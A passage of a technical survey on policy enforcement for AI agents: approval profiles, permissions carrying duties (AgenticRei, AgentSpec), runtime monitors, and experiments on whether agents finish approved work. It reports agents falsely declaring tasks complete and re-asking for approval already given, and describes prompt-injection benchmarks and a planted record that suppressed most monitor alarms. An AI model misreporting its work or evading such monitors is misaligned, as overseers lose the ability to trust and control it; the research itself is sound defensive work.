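McGuinness made re-evaluation the only way to complete a request in the basic profile because approvals can take days, and policy or risk may change in that time. If the PDP refuses the second request, it should give a reason and suggest what the PEP should do next:

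| Reason | How it could arise in the install | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | The PEP asks after 16:20, or the operator has withdrawn the approval | Submit a new access request |
| `out_of_scope` | The agent now wants to install a different package | Submit a new access request |
| `grant_pending` | The operator has approved, but the company's systems have not caught up | Try again later |
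| `policy_denied` | The company has declared a freeze on production changes | Stop |
| `approval_unverifiable` | The PDP cannot match the approval to a genuine record | Stop |

A permit with a pre-obligation, by contrast, can let the install run during a freeze. In the XACML version, the PDP returns Permit at 14:00 with the duty `obtainApproval`, and the PEP waits for the operator. If the company declares a freeze at 15:00 and the operator, who hasn't heard about it, approves at 15:20, the PEP has fulfilled its duty and runs the install. A programmer could make the PEP query the PDP again, but the obligation doesn't require it.

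| | Requestable denial | Permit with a pre-obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Who waits for the operator? | The approval service keeps the request open, and the agent can do other work | The PEP holds the call |
| Who makes the final decision? | The PDP, after the approval | The PEP, when the approval arrives |
| What if a freeze begins meanwhile? | The PDP refuses the second request | The PEP installs the package unless it checks again |
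| What does a PEP do if it has never heard of the mechanism? | Blocks the install | May install without approval |

The last row may help explain why the approval profile advanced while the obligations proposal stalled. The approval profile is safe without negotiation because an old PEP that ignores `access_request` still receives `"decision": false` and blocks the install. If an old PEP ignores an obligation, it receives `"decision": true` and can allow the action without fulfilling the obligation.

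The design also addresses Duan's complaint about approval obligations in XACML, because the PDP makes the real decision. But the company has to run an approval service, and each approved install requires two policy decisions instead of one. When a developer answers a prompt within seconds at the same terminal, as in most coding agents, holding the call is simpler, and little is likely to change during the wait.

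Re-evaluation cannot help with the notice to the security officer, which is due after the install. The PDP could attach the notice to the final `true` decision as an obligation in `context`, but it would again have no standard meaning there.

### Who approves, and for how long

The approval service must check that the approver is eligible, including under any company rule against approving one's own request. The company could then require approval from an operator, whereas a coding agent's approval prompt goes to whoever is running the session.

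The approver can be a person, but McGuinness also lists policy engines, risk-scoring systems and language models as possible evaluators. The service can approve a low-risk request immediately and return a task handle already marked as approved. According to the profile, agents may produce so many requests that a deployment needing a person for each one would be unusable. The PEP receives the same `approved` status whether or not a person approved the request, so a company that requires human approval has to set this up in the service.

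Broad approvals also reduce the number of requests. In the profile's example, an agent preparing a report for a customer needs a search tool from the company's customer database. The agent's owner approves the whole class of database tools for seven days, and the PDP permits later calls to those tools without a new request. Such an approval resembles the saved approvals in coding agents, but it expires, and the PDP must check at each use whether anyone has revoked it.

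By default, even the narrow approval for the install covers the same agent, package and host for an hour, until 16:20, so the agent could repeat the install in that time. If the company wanted each approval to work only once, its PDP would have to track which ones the agent had used, as Strobilus can.

### The five questions

The obligations column follows Babeanu's definition.

| Question | Permit with an obligation | Approval profile |
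|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The PEP | The PEP must block the install and ask the PDP again after approval. It may request approval but doesn't have to, and the operator has no stated duty to answer |
| What triggers the duty? | A true or false decision that comes with an obligation | A false decision triggers the block; an approval makes a second evaluation necessary before the install can run |
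| What must that party do, and by when? | Perform the named action before allowing access; the definition includes no deadline | Submit any request before the denial's expiry time, and use any approval before it expires |
| Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code? | The response names the duty, and the PEP's code performs it; a registry would fix its meaning | Policy determines whether approval is needed, and the approval service's settings determine who can give it |
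| What happens if nobody does it? | A PEP that follows the rule denies access, while an older one may allow it | The request lapses and the install remains blocked |

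## AgenticRei: duties attached to permissions for language-model agents

AgenticRei is a research prototype that Joshi and colleagues described in June 2026. It attaches duties, such as notifying the security officer, to the permission itself and assigns them to the agent. AuthZEN has no standard way to require such a notice. AgenticRei's policy language comes from Rei, which Lalana Kagal developed at HP Labs in 2002. Kagal is also one of AgenticRei's four designers.

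### Rei's four kinds of rule

Rei draws on deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. Kagal (2002), in *Rei*, gives an example of each kind of rule:

| Rule | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Allows an action | HP Labs employees may use a printer |
| Prohibition | Forbids an action | Students may not use the faculty printer |
| Obligation | Requires an action | Employees must display their badges at work |
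| Dispensation | Cancels an obligation | John need not pay alimony once his former wife remarries |

A dispensation, which KAoS calls a negative obligation or waiver, releases an agent from a duty. If the dispensation has priority, the agent owes the duty only if the obligation's condition O is true and the dispensation's condition D is false (O ∧ ¬D). In the 2002 version, dispensations outrank obligations by default, but a policy can reverse this.

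Messages can also create duties. An agent that accepts a request must carry it out, and if the sender cancels the request, the agent receives a dispensation. Kagal thought that an agent that hands a duty to another agent should then have to tell the party owed the duty who is now responsible, and check that the other agent performs it. Rei did not yet support this.

In another example, Mark lets Joan use his car as long as she fills the tank. Version 2.0 of Rei represents such arrangements with a property called `provision`. Kagal explains in *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0* that the attached duty becomes active only after the agent has used the permission. Dougherty and colleagues use the same word for a condition that must already hold, which is nearly the opposite.

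Rei's designers, unlike Ponder's, did not assume that subjects always obey. In *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, Kagal, Finin and Joshi let a subject compare the effects of meeting and neglecting a duty before deciding whether to meet it. A monitoring service reports the subject's actions to the policy engine, which works out which duties are outstanding. Kagal's dissertation, *A Policy-Based Approach to Governing Autonomous Behavior in Distributed Environments*, presents this freedom to choose as an advantage because it gives agents more autonomy.

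Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, from the KAoS team, objected in *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* that Rei's engine could only answer queries about policies, so it offered little or no protection from agents that ignored them. Rei's designers did enforce some policies in Vigil, a security system that controlled access to printers, lamps and other office devices. But Vigil used Rei for roles, permissions, prohibitions and delegation, not for obligations.

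### From tool call to verdict

AgenticRei adds enforcement to Rei. Software between the agent and its tools extracts the agent, action and resource from each call and collects any credentials, which are statements from an authority such as "the treasury approved this". It discards credentials from issuers the policy does not trust. The policy engine then returns PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY, which the software enforces, and only a PERMIT can have duties attached.

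Messages between agents go through the same process. Any failure inside the engine, such as a timeout, produces DEFAULT-DENY, so permissions fail closed.

The software also records every decision in an audit log, including the rule that matched and a fingerprint of the policies in force. This partly covers the company's duty to log installs, although the duty would not appear in the policy. The log includes attribute names but not their values, so an auditor might not be able to tell which package the agent installed. The log is also not tamper-evident.

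The prototype checks whether a credential's issuer is on the trusted list, but does not yet check the credential's signature. Work to connect it to production agent software was still under way.

### The duty to notify the security chief

One of the published policies lets any agent install software on a managed host, and obliges the agent to notify the chief information security officer. With the names changed to fit the company's install, its main rules look like this:

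```
ex:NotifyOfficer a deontic:Obligation ;
  deontic:actor      ex:Installer ;
  deontic:action     ex:SendNotice ;
  deontic:obligedTo  ex:SecurityOfficer ;
  rdfs:comment       "Tell the security officer about this install" .

ex:MayInstall a deontic:Permission ;
  deontic:actor      ex:Installer ;
  deontic:action     ex:InstallPackage ;
  deontic:constraint ex:IsProductionHost ;
  deontic:provision  ex:NotifyOfficer .
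```

`ex:Installer` is a variable that stands for whichever agent makes the call. The last line attaches the duty to the permission. When the maintenance agent asks to install nginx on `web-01`, the following happens:

1. The engine finds the permission and the attached duty, and returns both.
2. The software runs the install. Before it returns the result, a component called the ObligationManager registers the duty with a deadline.
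3. The software adds the text of the duty to the tool result, so the agent reads it together with the news that the install succeeded.
4. The agent may now send the notice.
5. If the deadline passes and nobody has discharged the duty, the ObligationManager runs an escalation callback. This is a piece of code that could, for example, page a duty officer.

The reminder reaches the agent when it needs to act, which is probably better than a line in an instruction file it read hours earlier. But attackers also plant instructions in tool results, so a model trained to distrust instructions there might ignore a real duty.

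Joshi and colleagues write that the policy permits the install only if the agent accepts the duty. But their pipeline has no step for the agent to accept it, so the install runs whether or not the agent intends to fulfil the duty.

The published policy also has a gap because it denies any action it does not explicitly permit, and it permits installs but not notices. Unless another policy lets the agent contact the security officer, AgenticRei would apparently block the required notice, and the company would need to add a permission for it. KAoS could also block a required notice in a "tyrannical" domain.

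The policy doesn't contain the deadline either, and the paper does not explain where the ObligationManager gets it. Rei 2.0 has properties for both a time limit and a penalty, so the company could in principle add these lines to the obligation:

```
  deontic:endingConstraint ex:TenMinutesAfterInstall ;
  deontic:sanction         ex:NoFurtherInstalls ;
```

None of AgenticRei's published policies use these properties, and the prototype's feature list does not include penalties. An escalation callback could still suspend the agent's right to install, but that penalty would be implemented in code.

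### A report owed unless the counterparty is exempt

A second policy governs an agent that makes payments for a financial company. The agent may make a high-value payment only with a credential from the company's treasury. This permission carries a duty to file a Currency Transaction Report with the US agency FinCEN. A dispensation cancels the duty if the counterparty is legally exempt.

For a high-value payment, the policy is meant to work like this:

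| Treasury approval? | Counterparty | Verdict | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | PROHIBIT | Not owed |
| Yes | Ordinary | PERMIT | Owed |
| Yes | Exempt | PERMIT | Waived |

Two priority statements produce these results. One ranks the permission for approved payments above the prohibition, and the other ranks the dispensation above the duty to report. In Cedar, the exception for approved payments would have to be written into the prohibition itself. In AgenticRei, both priorities have names, so an auditor can find them and a higher authority can control who changes them.

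The paper's prose also calls the treasury's approval a dispensation, but the code makes it a condition on a permission. The code is right, because the approval lifts a prohibition rather than releasing anyone from a duty. Joshi and colleagues recommend the same pattern for human review of other high-risk actions. For the install, the policy could name the authority whose operators may approve, which the coding agents' rules cannot do. But it would not oblige the agent to seek approval or the operator to answer.

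The published approval condition checks only who issued the credential. It does not tie the credential to an amount or recipient, so an agent could reuse one approval for a different payment. Ponder's voting example had a similar weakness. A real deployment would need a narrower condition. It would also need permissions for small payments and for filing the report, which the published policy lacks.

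The 15-day limit for the report appears only in a comment. An agent can read the comment, but the policy engine does not treat the limit as a deadline.

The policy has the advantage of stating the threshold for high-value payments explicitly. Joshi and colleagues worry about "authority creep", in which a company gradually relaxes an agent's confirmation requirements until the agent can make decisions that nobody deliberately entrusted to it. If the threshold is in the policy, raising it requires a policy change that an auditor can trace.

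### What the system guarantees

Joshi and colleagues separate issuing a duty from discharging it. Issuing is deterministic, because the ObligationManager registers the duty once the engine has permitted the install, whatever the language model does. Discharging it depends on the agent's later behaviour, which the system can check only through deadlines and audits.

If the agent never sends the notice, AgenticRei can detect the lapse and tell somebody, but by then the package is already on the production host. This improves on Ponder, which had no way to mark a duty as overdue, though a KAoS enabler could have sent the notice for the agent.

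The performance test measures only how long a decision takes. On a single machine, checking for prohibitions and permissions and looking up any duties took less than 10 milliseconds in total, which is fast enough to check every tool call. The engine's own query took less than one millisecond, and communication between the two programs took most of the rest. The researchers call these measurements preliminary and do not report how the time grows with more policies or many agents at once.

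The AgenticRei paper also does not report how often language-model agents fulfilled their duties, or whether attaching the duty to the tool result worked better than putting it in the agent's instructions. These are the most important missing results because the agent is the one that must fulfill the duties.

### Credentials as proof of discharge

The ObligationManager must check whether the agent has discharged the duty to determine whether to escalate. It could look for a later call to the notification tool, but that call might fail or contain an empty message. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled what should count as evidence.

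They propose using Verifiable Credentials, a web standard for digitally signed statements. For the install, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the notice.
2. The security officer's system receives it and issues a signed credential confirming receipt.
3. AgenticRei checks the signature and stores the credential in the same database as the duty.
4. An auditor can then use a single query to list every duty issued that month, with its deadline and proof of discharge.

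This is stronger evidence than anything the agent or its tools can report, because it comes from the recipient. It could also work between companies if they trust a common authority for signatures. In the payments example, a receipt from FinCEN would serve the same purpose.

The proposal works only if recipients are willing and able to issue credentials. If the officer's system is down, a diligent agent would look the same as a negligent one. A receipt also doesn't prove that the officer read the notice or that a financial report was accurate.

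Storing duties and proofs together would also let a policy refuse an agent's next install while an earlier notice was overdue, as in Xu and Fong's proposal. This would require a design change, because the current policy database holds stable rules and not the history of each agent.

### Do existing engines lack duties?

In their abstract, Joshi and colleagues write that XACML, Rego and Cedar "address only the permit/prohibit subset" of what companies need. This is true of Cedar. Rego has no built-in construct for duties, but a policy author can return them as data.

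It is wrong about XACML, as the paper's discussion of related work shows. That discussion describes XACML's obligations as "PEP-directed annotations without lifecycle management" and contrasts them with duties derived from permissions. The point about lifecycle management is fair, because standard XACML does not track whether anyone has fulfilled a duty. But an XACML obligation can arise from a Permit, much as AgenticRei's duty to notify does.

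The AgenticRei paper also reports no known production enforcement engine that attaches a duty to a permission in this way. But Axiomatics sells one, and OpenTDF also supports obligations.

XACML and AgenticRei differ mainly in who bears the duty. XACML assigns it to the policy enforcement point (PEP), which can refuse the install if it cannot send a notice. AgenticRei assigns it to the agent and lets the install run before the duty is fulfilled. XACML's approach is more reliable for a simple notice, but AgenticRei's is more useful when only the agent can fulfill the duty, such as explaining why it chose a package.

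The researchers' criticism is more accurate for products built specifically for agents. Databricks' *Service policies* can allow a request, deny it or ask a user. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* returns allow or deny with audit metadata. Even *Agentao* (2026), a research system published two months after AgenticRei, has a permission function that can return only ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY.

It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that AgenticRei combines duties on the agent, deadlines, waivers and named priorities, which mainstream policy engines do not offer together. According to one version of the abstract, current production engines "mostly cannot" express such policies. The abstract by Joshi and colleagues for a July 2026 IEEE workshop omits "mostly", even though the paper's first example is a basic policy that Rego and Cedar can express.

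### The five questions

1. Who must act? The agent that the policy names, or whichever agent used the permission. The policy can also name the party to whom the agent owes the duty.
2. What triggers the duty? In the published examples, a permitted action. A refusal returns no duties.
3. What must that party do, and by when? Perform the action named in the obligation. The ObligationManager holds the deadline, which the published policies do not state in a form that the engine can use.
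4. Does the duty stand in the policy, or only in code? The duty and any dispensation are in the policy. Code handles the escalation.
5. What happens if nobody does it? The ObligationManager escalates the lapse after the deadline, but the original action stands.

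## Experiments on whether agents do what policy requires

AgenticRei's designers did not report how often agents performed the duties the system gave them. Other researchers have made similar measurements of whether agents follow written directions, get approval before acting, finish what a user has approved, and leave alone what a user has refused.

### How much agents leave undone

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest count. It uses the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written guides to produce files. A language model extracted 509 requirements from the material that the agents could see. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then attempted the tasks with no enforcement. They satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the requirements, so even the best model missed about one in seven. A miss was not necessarily an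 omission, because the agent may have done the step wrongly.

Every run ended with the agent declaring the task complete. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the benchmark's checks on 71.3% of tasks, so its declaration was wrong on the other 28.7%. The paper reports 37.9% as the highest rate of wrong declarations among the seven models, but by its definition this rate should equal the share of failed tasks, which reached 47.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

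SpecHarness, the remedy Li and colleagues propose, keeps a ledger of duties. It marks a duty as satisfied only on evidence from a trusted checker, and it does not let the agent finish while a mandatory duty is open. A company could build something similar from hooks. With SpecHarness, the average share of unmet directions fell from 17.4% to 9.3%, and the average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. The agents also received feedback and could repair their work, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. SpecHarness does not enforce requirements that are too vague to check.

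### AgentSpec: rules that can add an action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language whose rules have a trigger, conditions and an enforcement step, much like Ponder's event-condition-action rules. The trigger can be an action that the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or its attempt to finish. If all the conditions hold, the software takes one or more of these steps:

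- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead.
- `invoke_action` runs a set action.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it is about to break and makes it plan again.

The first two correspond to deny and ask, but `invoke_action` can express an obligation. For the install, a rule could look like this:

```
rule @notify_officer
trigger
    agent_finish
check
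    installed_on_production
    !officer_notified
enforce
    invoke_action(notify_officer)
end
```

A programmer would write the two conditions as short functions. If the agent installs something and tries to finish without notifying the officer, the enforcement software sends the notice. That software is the duty bearer, as in XACML. The rule has no deadline, so an agent that spends an hour on other servers after the install delays the notice by an hour.

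The original experiments mostly tested prohibitions. Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Test | Result with AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky instructions | Rules matched 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code |
| Household robot | Ten categories of hazardous task | It completed no hazardous tasks, compared with up to 78.57% in a category without the rules |
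| Self-driving car | Eight situations that had led to traffic violations | It obeyed the law in every run |

The AgentSpec paper reports that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code. That figure seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code never contained the intended fault. The researchers also acted as the user, and let 58 of the 333 matched programs run because they judged them harmless. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds.

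Only the driving test included duties to act. In some of its scenarios, the car had failed to give way, change lanes or overtake. The rules changed settings such as the following distance, and a conventional motion planner then drove the car, so the results are weak evidence of whether a language model performs its duties. The researchers also wrote the code-writing agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested.

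In another test, a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the rules instead. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving situations. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

Li and colleagues later used AgentSpec as a baseline in a comparison with SpecHarness, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model throughout. AgentSpec cut unmet directions from 13.6% to 8.8%, and SpecHarness cut them to 6.3%. The difference was much larger for false declarations of success, which ended 24.1% of runs with AgentSpec and 6.9% with SpecHarness. AgentSpec can control an action without checking that the action had the required effect.

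How well its rules work also depends heavily on who writes them and for what purpose. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the rules catch essentially every attack in which the agent takes a forbidden action, but that rules written for one set of tools catch almost nothing when applied to another. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used three default rules, against deleting files, uploading data and opening system files. These rules are poorly suited to detecting an agent that gradually abandons its assigned goal, and they would not detect an agent's failure to give a required notice either.

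### Computing what an in-car assistant still owes

A written policy for a car's voice assistant requires it to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* describes a system in which a language model compiles such rules once, at the start of the first conversation. The window rule becomes:

| Part | Content |
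|---|---|
| Trigger | The assistant turns on the air conditioning |
| Information to read | The position of each window |
| Condition | The position is greater than 20 |
| Action owed | Close that window |

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is 100% open, and the two rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The driver asks for air conditioning, and the assistant drafts a single call to turn it on. Ordinary code then computes:

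owed = required \ (done ∪ drafted)

Here the required actions are closing the driver's and passenger's windows. The assistant has neither done nor drafted either one, so both are outstanding. The system returns the two calls, ready to run, with the readings that made them necessary. When the assistant adds the calls to its draft, the system simulates the new draft, finds both windows closed and lists no further actions.

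The simulation also catches violations that the draft would cause. If the draft had included opening every window to 50% with the air conditioning on, the system would have flagged the violation before any window moved.

This is a duty on the assistant to act. The system makes it a pre-obligation by holding the draft until the assistant has included the missing actions. This is more helpful than a `Stop` hook that only reports a failure, because the assistant only has to copy the calls it is given. But the number of revisions is limited, and the published algorithm appears to release the last draft even if required actions are still missing, in which case it would fail open. If the compiler cannot produce a valid call for a rule, the system treats that rule as advisory.

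The researchers entered the system in a competition based on CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants. Their assistant used Claude Opus 4.8 and tried each of 30 hidden tasks three times:

| Measure | With the system | Organizers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded on all three tries | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Tasks that succeeded at least once | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Success rate of a single try | 66.7% | 60.0% |

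The gain in the first row is one task, and these scores count whole tasks rather than individual duties. The system also has 25 other checks and a second model that reviews uncertain findings, and the paper does not measure the effect of the owed actions separately. The assistant succeeded on all three tries in five of the ten tasks that tested ordinary policy compliance, but there is no baseline for that result.

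The checking increased the time per turn from the baseline's 3.2 seconds to 19.2 seconds. Each try used 362,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 82,000 for the baseline.

### Requiring approval before risky actions

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests approval as a condition on a permission. Its five rules each cover one class of risky action: deleting or cancelling things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or its configuration. The first rule is:

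□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

The square means "always", and the filled diamond means "at some time in the past". Whenever the agent takes a destructive action during the run, someone must already have approved it. The researchers call these rules obligations, though nobody has a duty to seek or give approval.

The researchers replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, instead of running any agents. They assigned each tool to a class by looking for keywords in its name. The recordings came mainly from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of innocent-looking calls leads to a harmful step.

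| Recorded runs | Runs in which at least one rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| GPT-4o's ordinary AgentDojo tasks, with no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

These rules raise too many false alarms for automatic blocking, and the researchers recommend using them only to select runs for human review. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules fired on 79.2% of legitimate runs, because users ask the agent to move money, which is also what the attacker wants.

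This problem comes largely from the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so none of its 6,899 runs in the study contains an approval. Only six STAC attacks contain a call that looks like an approval. Because the recordings almost never contained the approval that the rules checked for, the rules worked as a list of risky verbs. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires confirmation, the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. This benchmark would suit approval rules much better, but it contains no attacks.

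Another problem, which better recordings alone would not solve, is that the monitor discarded the details of each call. In STAC, any approval therefore cleared every later risky action in the same run. In the install example, an operator's approval to install nginx on `web-01` could then cover installing a different package on `pay-03`. The paper proposes limiting approval of a payment to its exact payee and amount.

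The researchers could not test this without approvals, but they tested a similar refinement. In their example, two banking runs make the same three calls: read the inbox, list past transactions, and send money. In one run the money goes to a supplier the user has dealt with before, and in the other it goes to an account number from a planted email. A rule that fires only for payees missing from the account history can distinguish the two runs. On the banking tasks, replacing the general rule on moving money with this one cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

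An attacker could suppress 94% of the banking alarms from the first version of this rule by planting a line formatted like an account record. The researchers fixed this by accepting a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made, and detection did not get worse. Approvals would presumably need the same protection, since an attacker could also plant a line saying the operator had agreed.

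### The duties that an approval creates

When a user approves action A and refuses action B, the agent has two duties: to finish A, and to leave whatever B would have changed as it is. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, define the unfinished work as:

pending = approved in the latest decision \ done

The experiments count an action as done only if the system's records show its effect, regardless of what the agent reports in its closing message. The definition uses the user's latest decision because users may change their minds.

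They built 100 customer-service cases from τ-bench and ran each one twice per model, once with the user approving an action and once with the user refusing it. The models were GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each had 10 or 18 turns to finish, which served as a deadline. The study also tested the software that carries out approvals:

| Test | Approved actions left unfinished | Refused actions carried out |
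|---|---|---|
| Three models, paired decisions | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| The same models, approvals only | 68 of 3,300 | Not tested |
| CrewAI, after certain pauses | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Public n8n workflows | Not counted | 4 of 59 |

Both columns are necessary because an agent that never acts would carry out no refused actions but leave every approved one unfinished, while an agent that always acts would finish every approved action but also carry out every refused one.

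GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for four of the seven unfinished approvals, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other three. In at least four of the seven, the agent asked for confirmation again. One of these agents had found a price difference, so it was right to ask. Another cancelled the first of two orders and then asked about the second, although the user had already approved both. The record on refusals was perfect, but with 100 cases per model, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

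When each approved action was restated in the prompt, GPT-6.1-Sol's completions on a matched set of tasks rose from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the difference was not statistically significant in a task-by-task comparison. The other two models showed no clear benefit.

The largest failures came from software rather than models. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, saved the user's approval but in some situations never put the approved step back in its queue. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, CrewAI completed all 672 approved actions. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived in a single reply. In these cases the agent had already requested the right action, so a more reliable model would not have helped.

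Software also carried out actions that users had refused or withdrawn. In n8n, a tool for automating work, three of the four faulty workflows never checked whether the user had chosen "Approve" or "Reject". The fourth followed its rejection branch but then recorded the status as "Approved". In Agno, another agent framework, users approved a bank transfer, then withdrew it and approved a different one before the first had run. The first transfer still went out every time.

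Deng and colleagues deliberately chose risky cases and ran many variations of the same few actions. Their experiments found real faults, but the figures do not measure how often users would encounter them.

### Which duties could an assistant perform?

All these experiments start from a duty the agent could in principle carry out. To find how many written duties meet that condition, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents. Three language models from different providers then judged whether an AI assistant could itself comply with or violate each one in a single response or tool call. A majority said yes for 489 (48.8%), and all three agreed on 309.

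| Type of document | Obligations | Share that a majority accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' specifications for their own models | 572 | 68.0% |
| AI-transparency laws | 62 | 32.3% |
| Conduct rules for financial firms | 181 | 25.4% |
| Analytical guidance | 163 | 16.0% |

The remaining 25 obligations came from an acceptable-use policy for generative AI.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act shows why the legal figures are low. An assistant could easily tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but the law instead requires the provider to design the system so that people are informed. Rhodes and Singer predicted that 60–90% of Article 50's obligations would qualify, but only 39.3% did.

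If these figures are roughly right, about half of the duties in such documents must be carried out by something other than the agent, such as a company, a committee or a record-keeping system. A company that pasted its whole rulebook into an agent's instructions would give the agent many duties it cannot perform, and might never assign them to anyone who can.

A duty that passes the test may still be better assigned to something other than the agent. The maintenance agent could notify the security officer in one tool call, so that duty would pass, but the policy enforcement point (PEP) could send the notice more reliably.

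The exact share is uncertain. One human expert reviewed 60 of the obligations without knowing how the models had judged them. The expert agreed with 76.7% of the models' acceptances and would have accepted 36.7% of the obligations they rejected. Agreement with the acceptances was highest for AI companies' specifications (94.4%) and lowest for analytical guidance (50.0%).

Rhodes and Singer also tested models against the accepted obligations. GPT-4o violated mandatory rules in OpenAI's specification in 36.2% of tests, though the model version tested was 16 months older than the specification version. Claude Haiku 4.5 violated none of the mandatory rules in Anthropic's specification in 88 tests. These scores combine duties to act with duties to refrain, so they can't show which kind models neglect more.

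### Omitted actions and forbidden actions

Deng and colleagues' paired test gives the most direct comparison because it ran the same models on the same cases. The models sometimes failed to finish approved work but never did what the user had refused. Doing nothing satisfies every prohibition, so an agent that hesitates or asks unnecessary questions can violate only its obligations to act.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found the opposite pattern in long conversations, where models kept following requirements but broke prohibitions more often. The study gave 12 models three formatting requirements and five formatting prohibitions, then asked for a long report after 5 to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 included a required incident number every time, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5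 to 20% at turn 25.

The general claim in Gamage's title is broader than the results support. Only four models have results for each rule, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed nearly all the rules throughout. Compliance declined mainly for the ban on bullet points. Qwen 3.5 also broke that ban increasingly often. It obeyed the other four prohibitions at least 90% of the time but added a required tag to the end of its response less than half the time.

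The two studies are compatible. Models habitually use bullet points, so they must keep overriding that habit to obey a ban on them, but they have no similar habit of cancelling an order that the user has just told them to keep. Gamage's requirements also applied to every response, so each response gave the model an example to copy in the next. An agent that must send a notice once, after an install, has no such example. That requirement is more like the approved actions that Deng and colleagues' agents left unfinished.

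Enforcement software handles forbidden actions better than required ones. The monitor in *VIGIL* (2026) can block a call that breaks a prohibition or skips a required earlier step, but it must wait until the run ends to check whether the agent took a required later step.

Checking an agent's plan in advance can catch some omissions sooner. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, and a program verifies it against the policy before the agent calls any tools. During the run, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can consult the plan for another way forward. On 207 tasks with four models, no run broke the policy, while the best baseline complied in at most 93% of cases. Perfect compliance is unsurprising when a monitor blocks every offending call, so the gain in task completion is more informative. Agents' completion rates were 4.7 to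 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline's for each model and benchmark.

For the install, the verifier could reject a plan that doesn't include notifying the security officer. This resembles how KAoS inserts a notification into a rescue plan. But in SOTERIA's normal mode the plan only guides the agent, so the agent could follow it through the install and then stop without notifying the officer.
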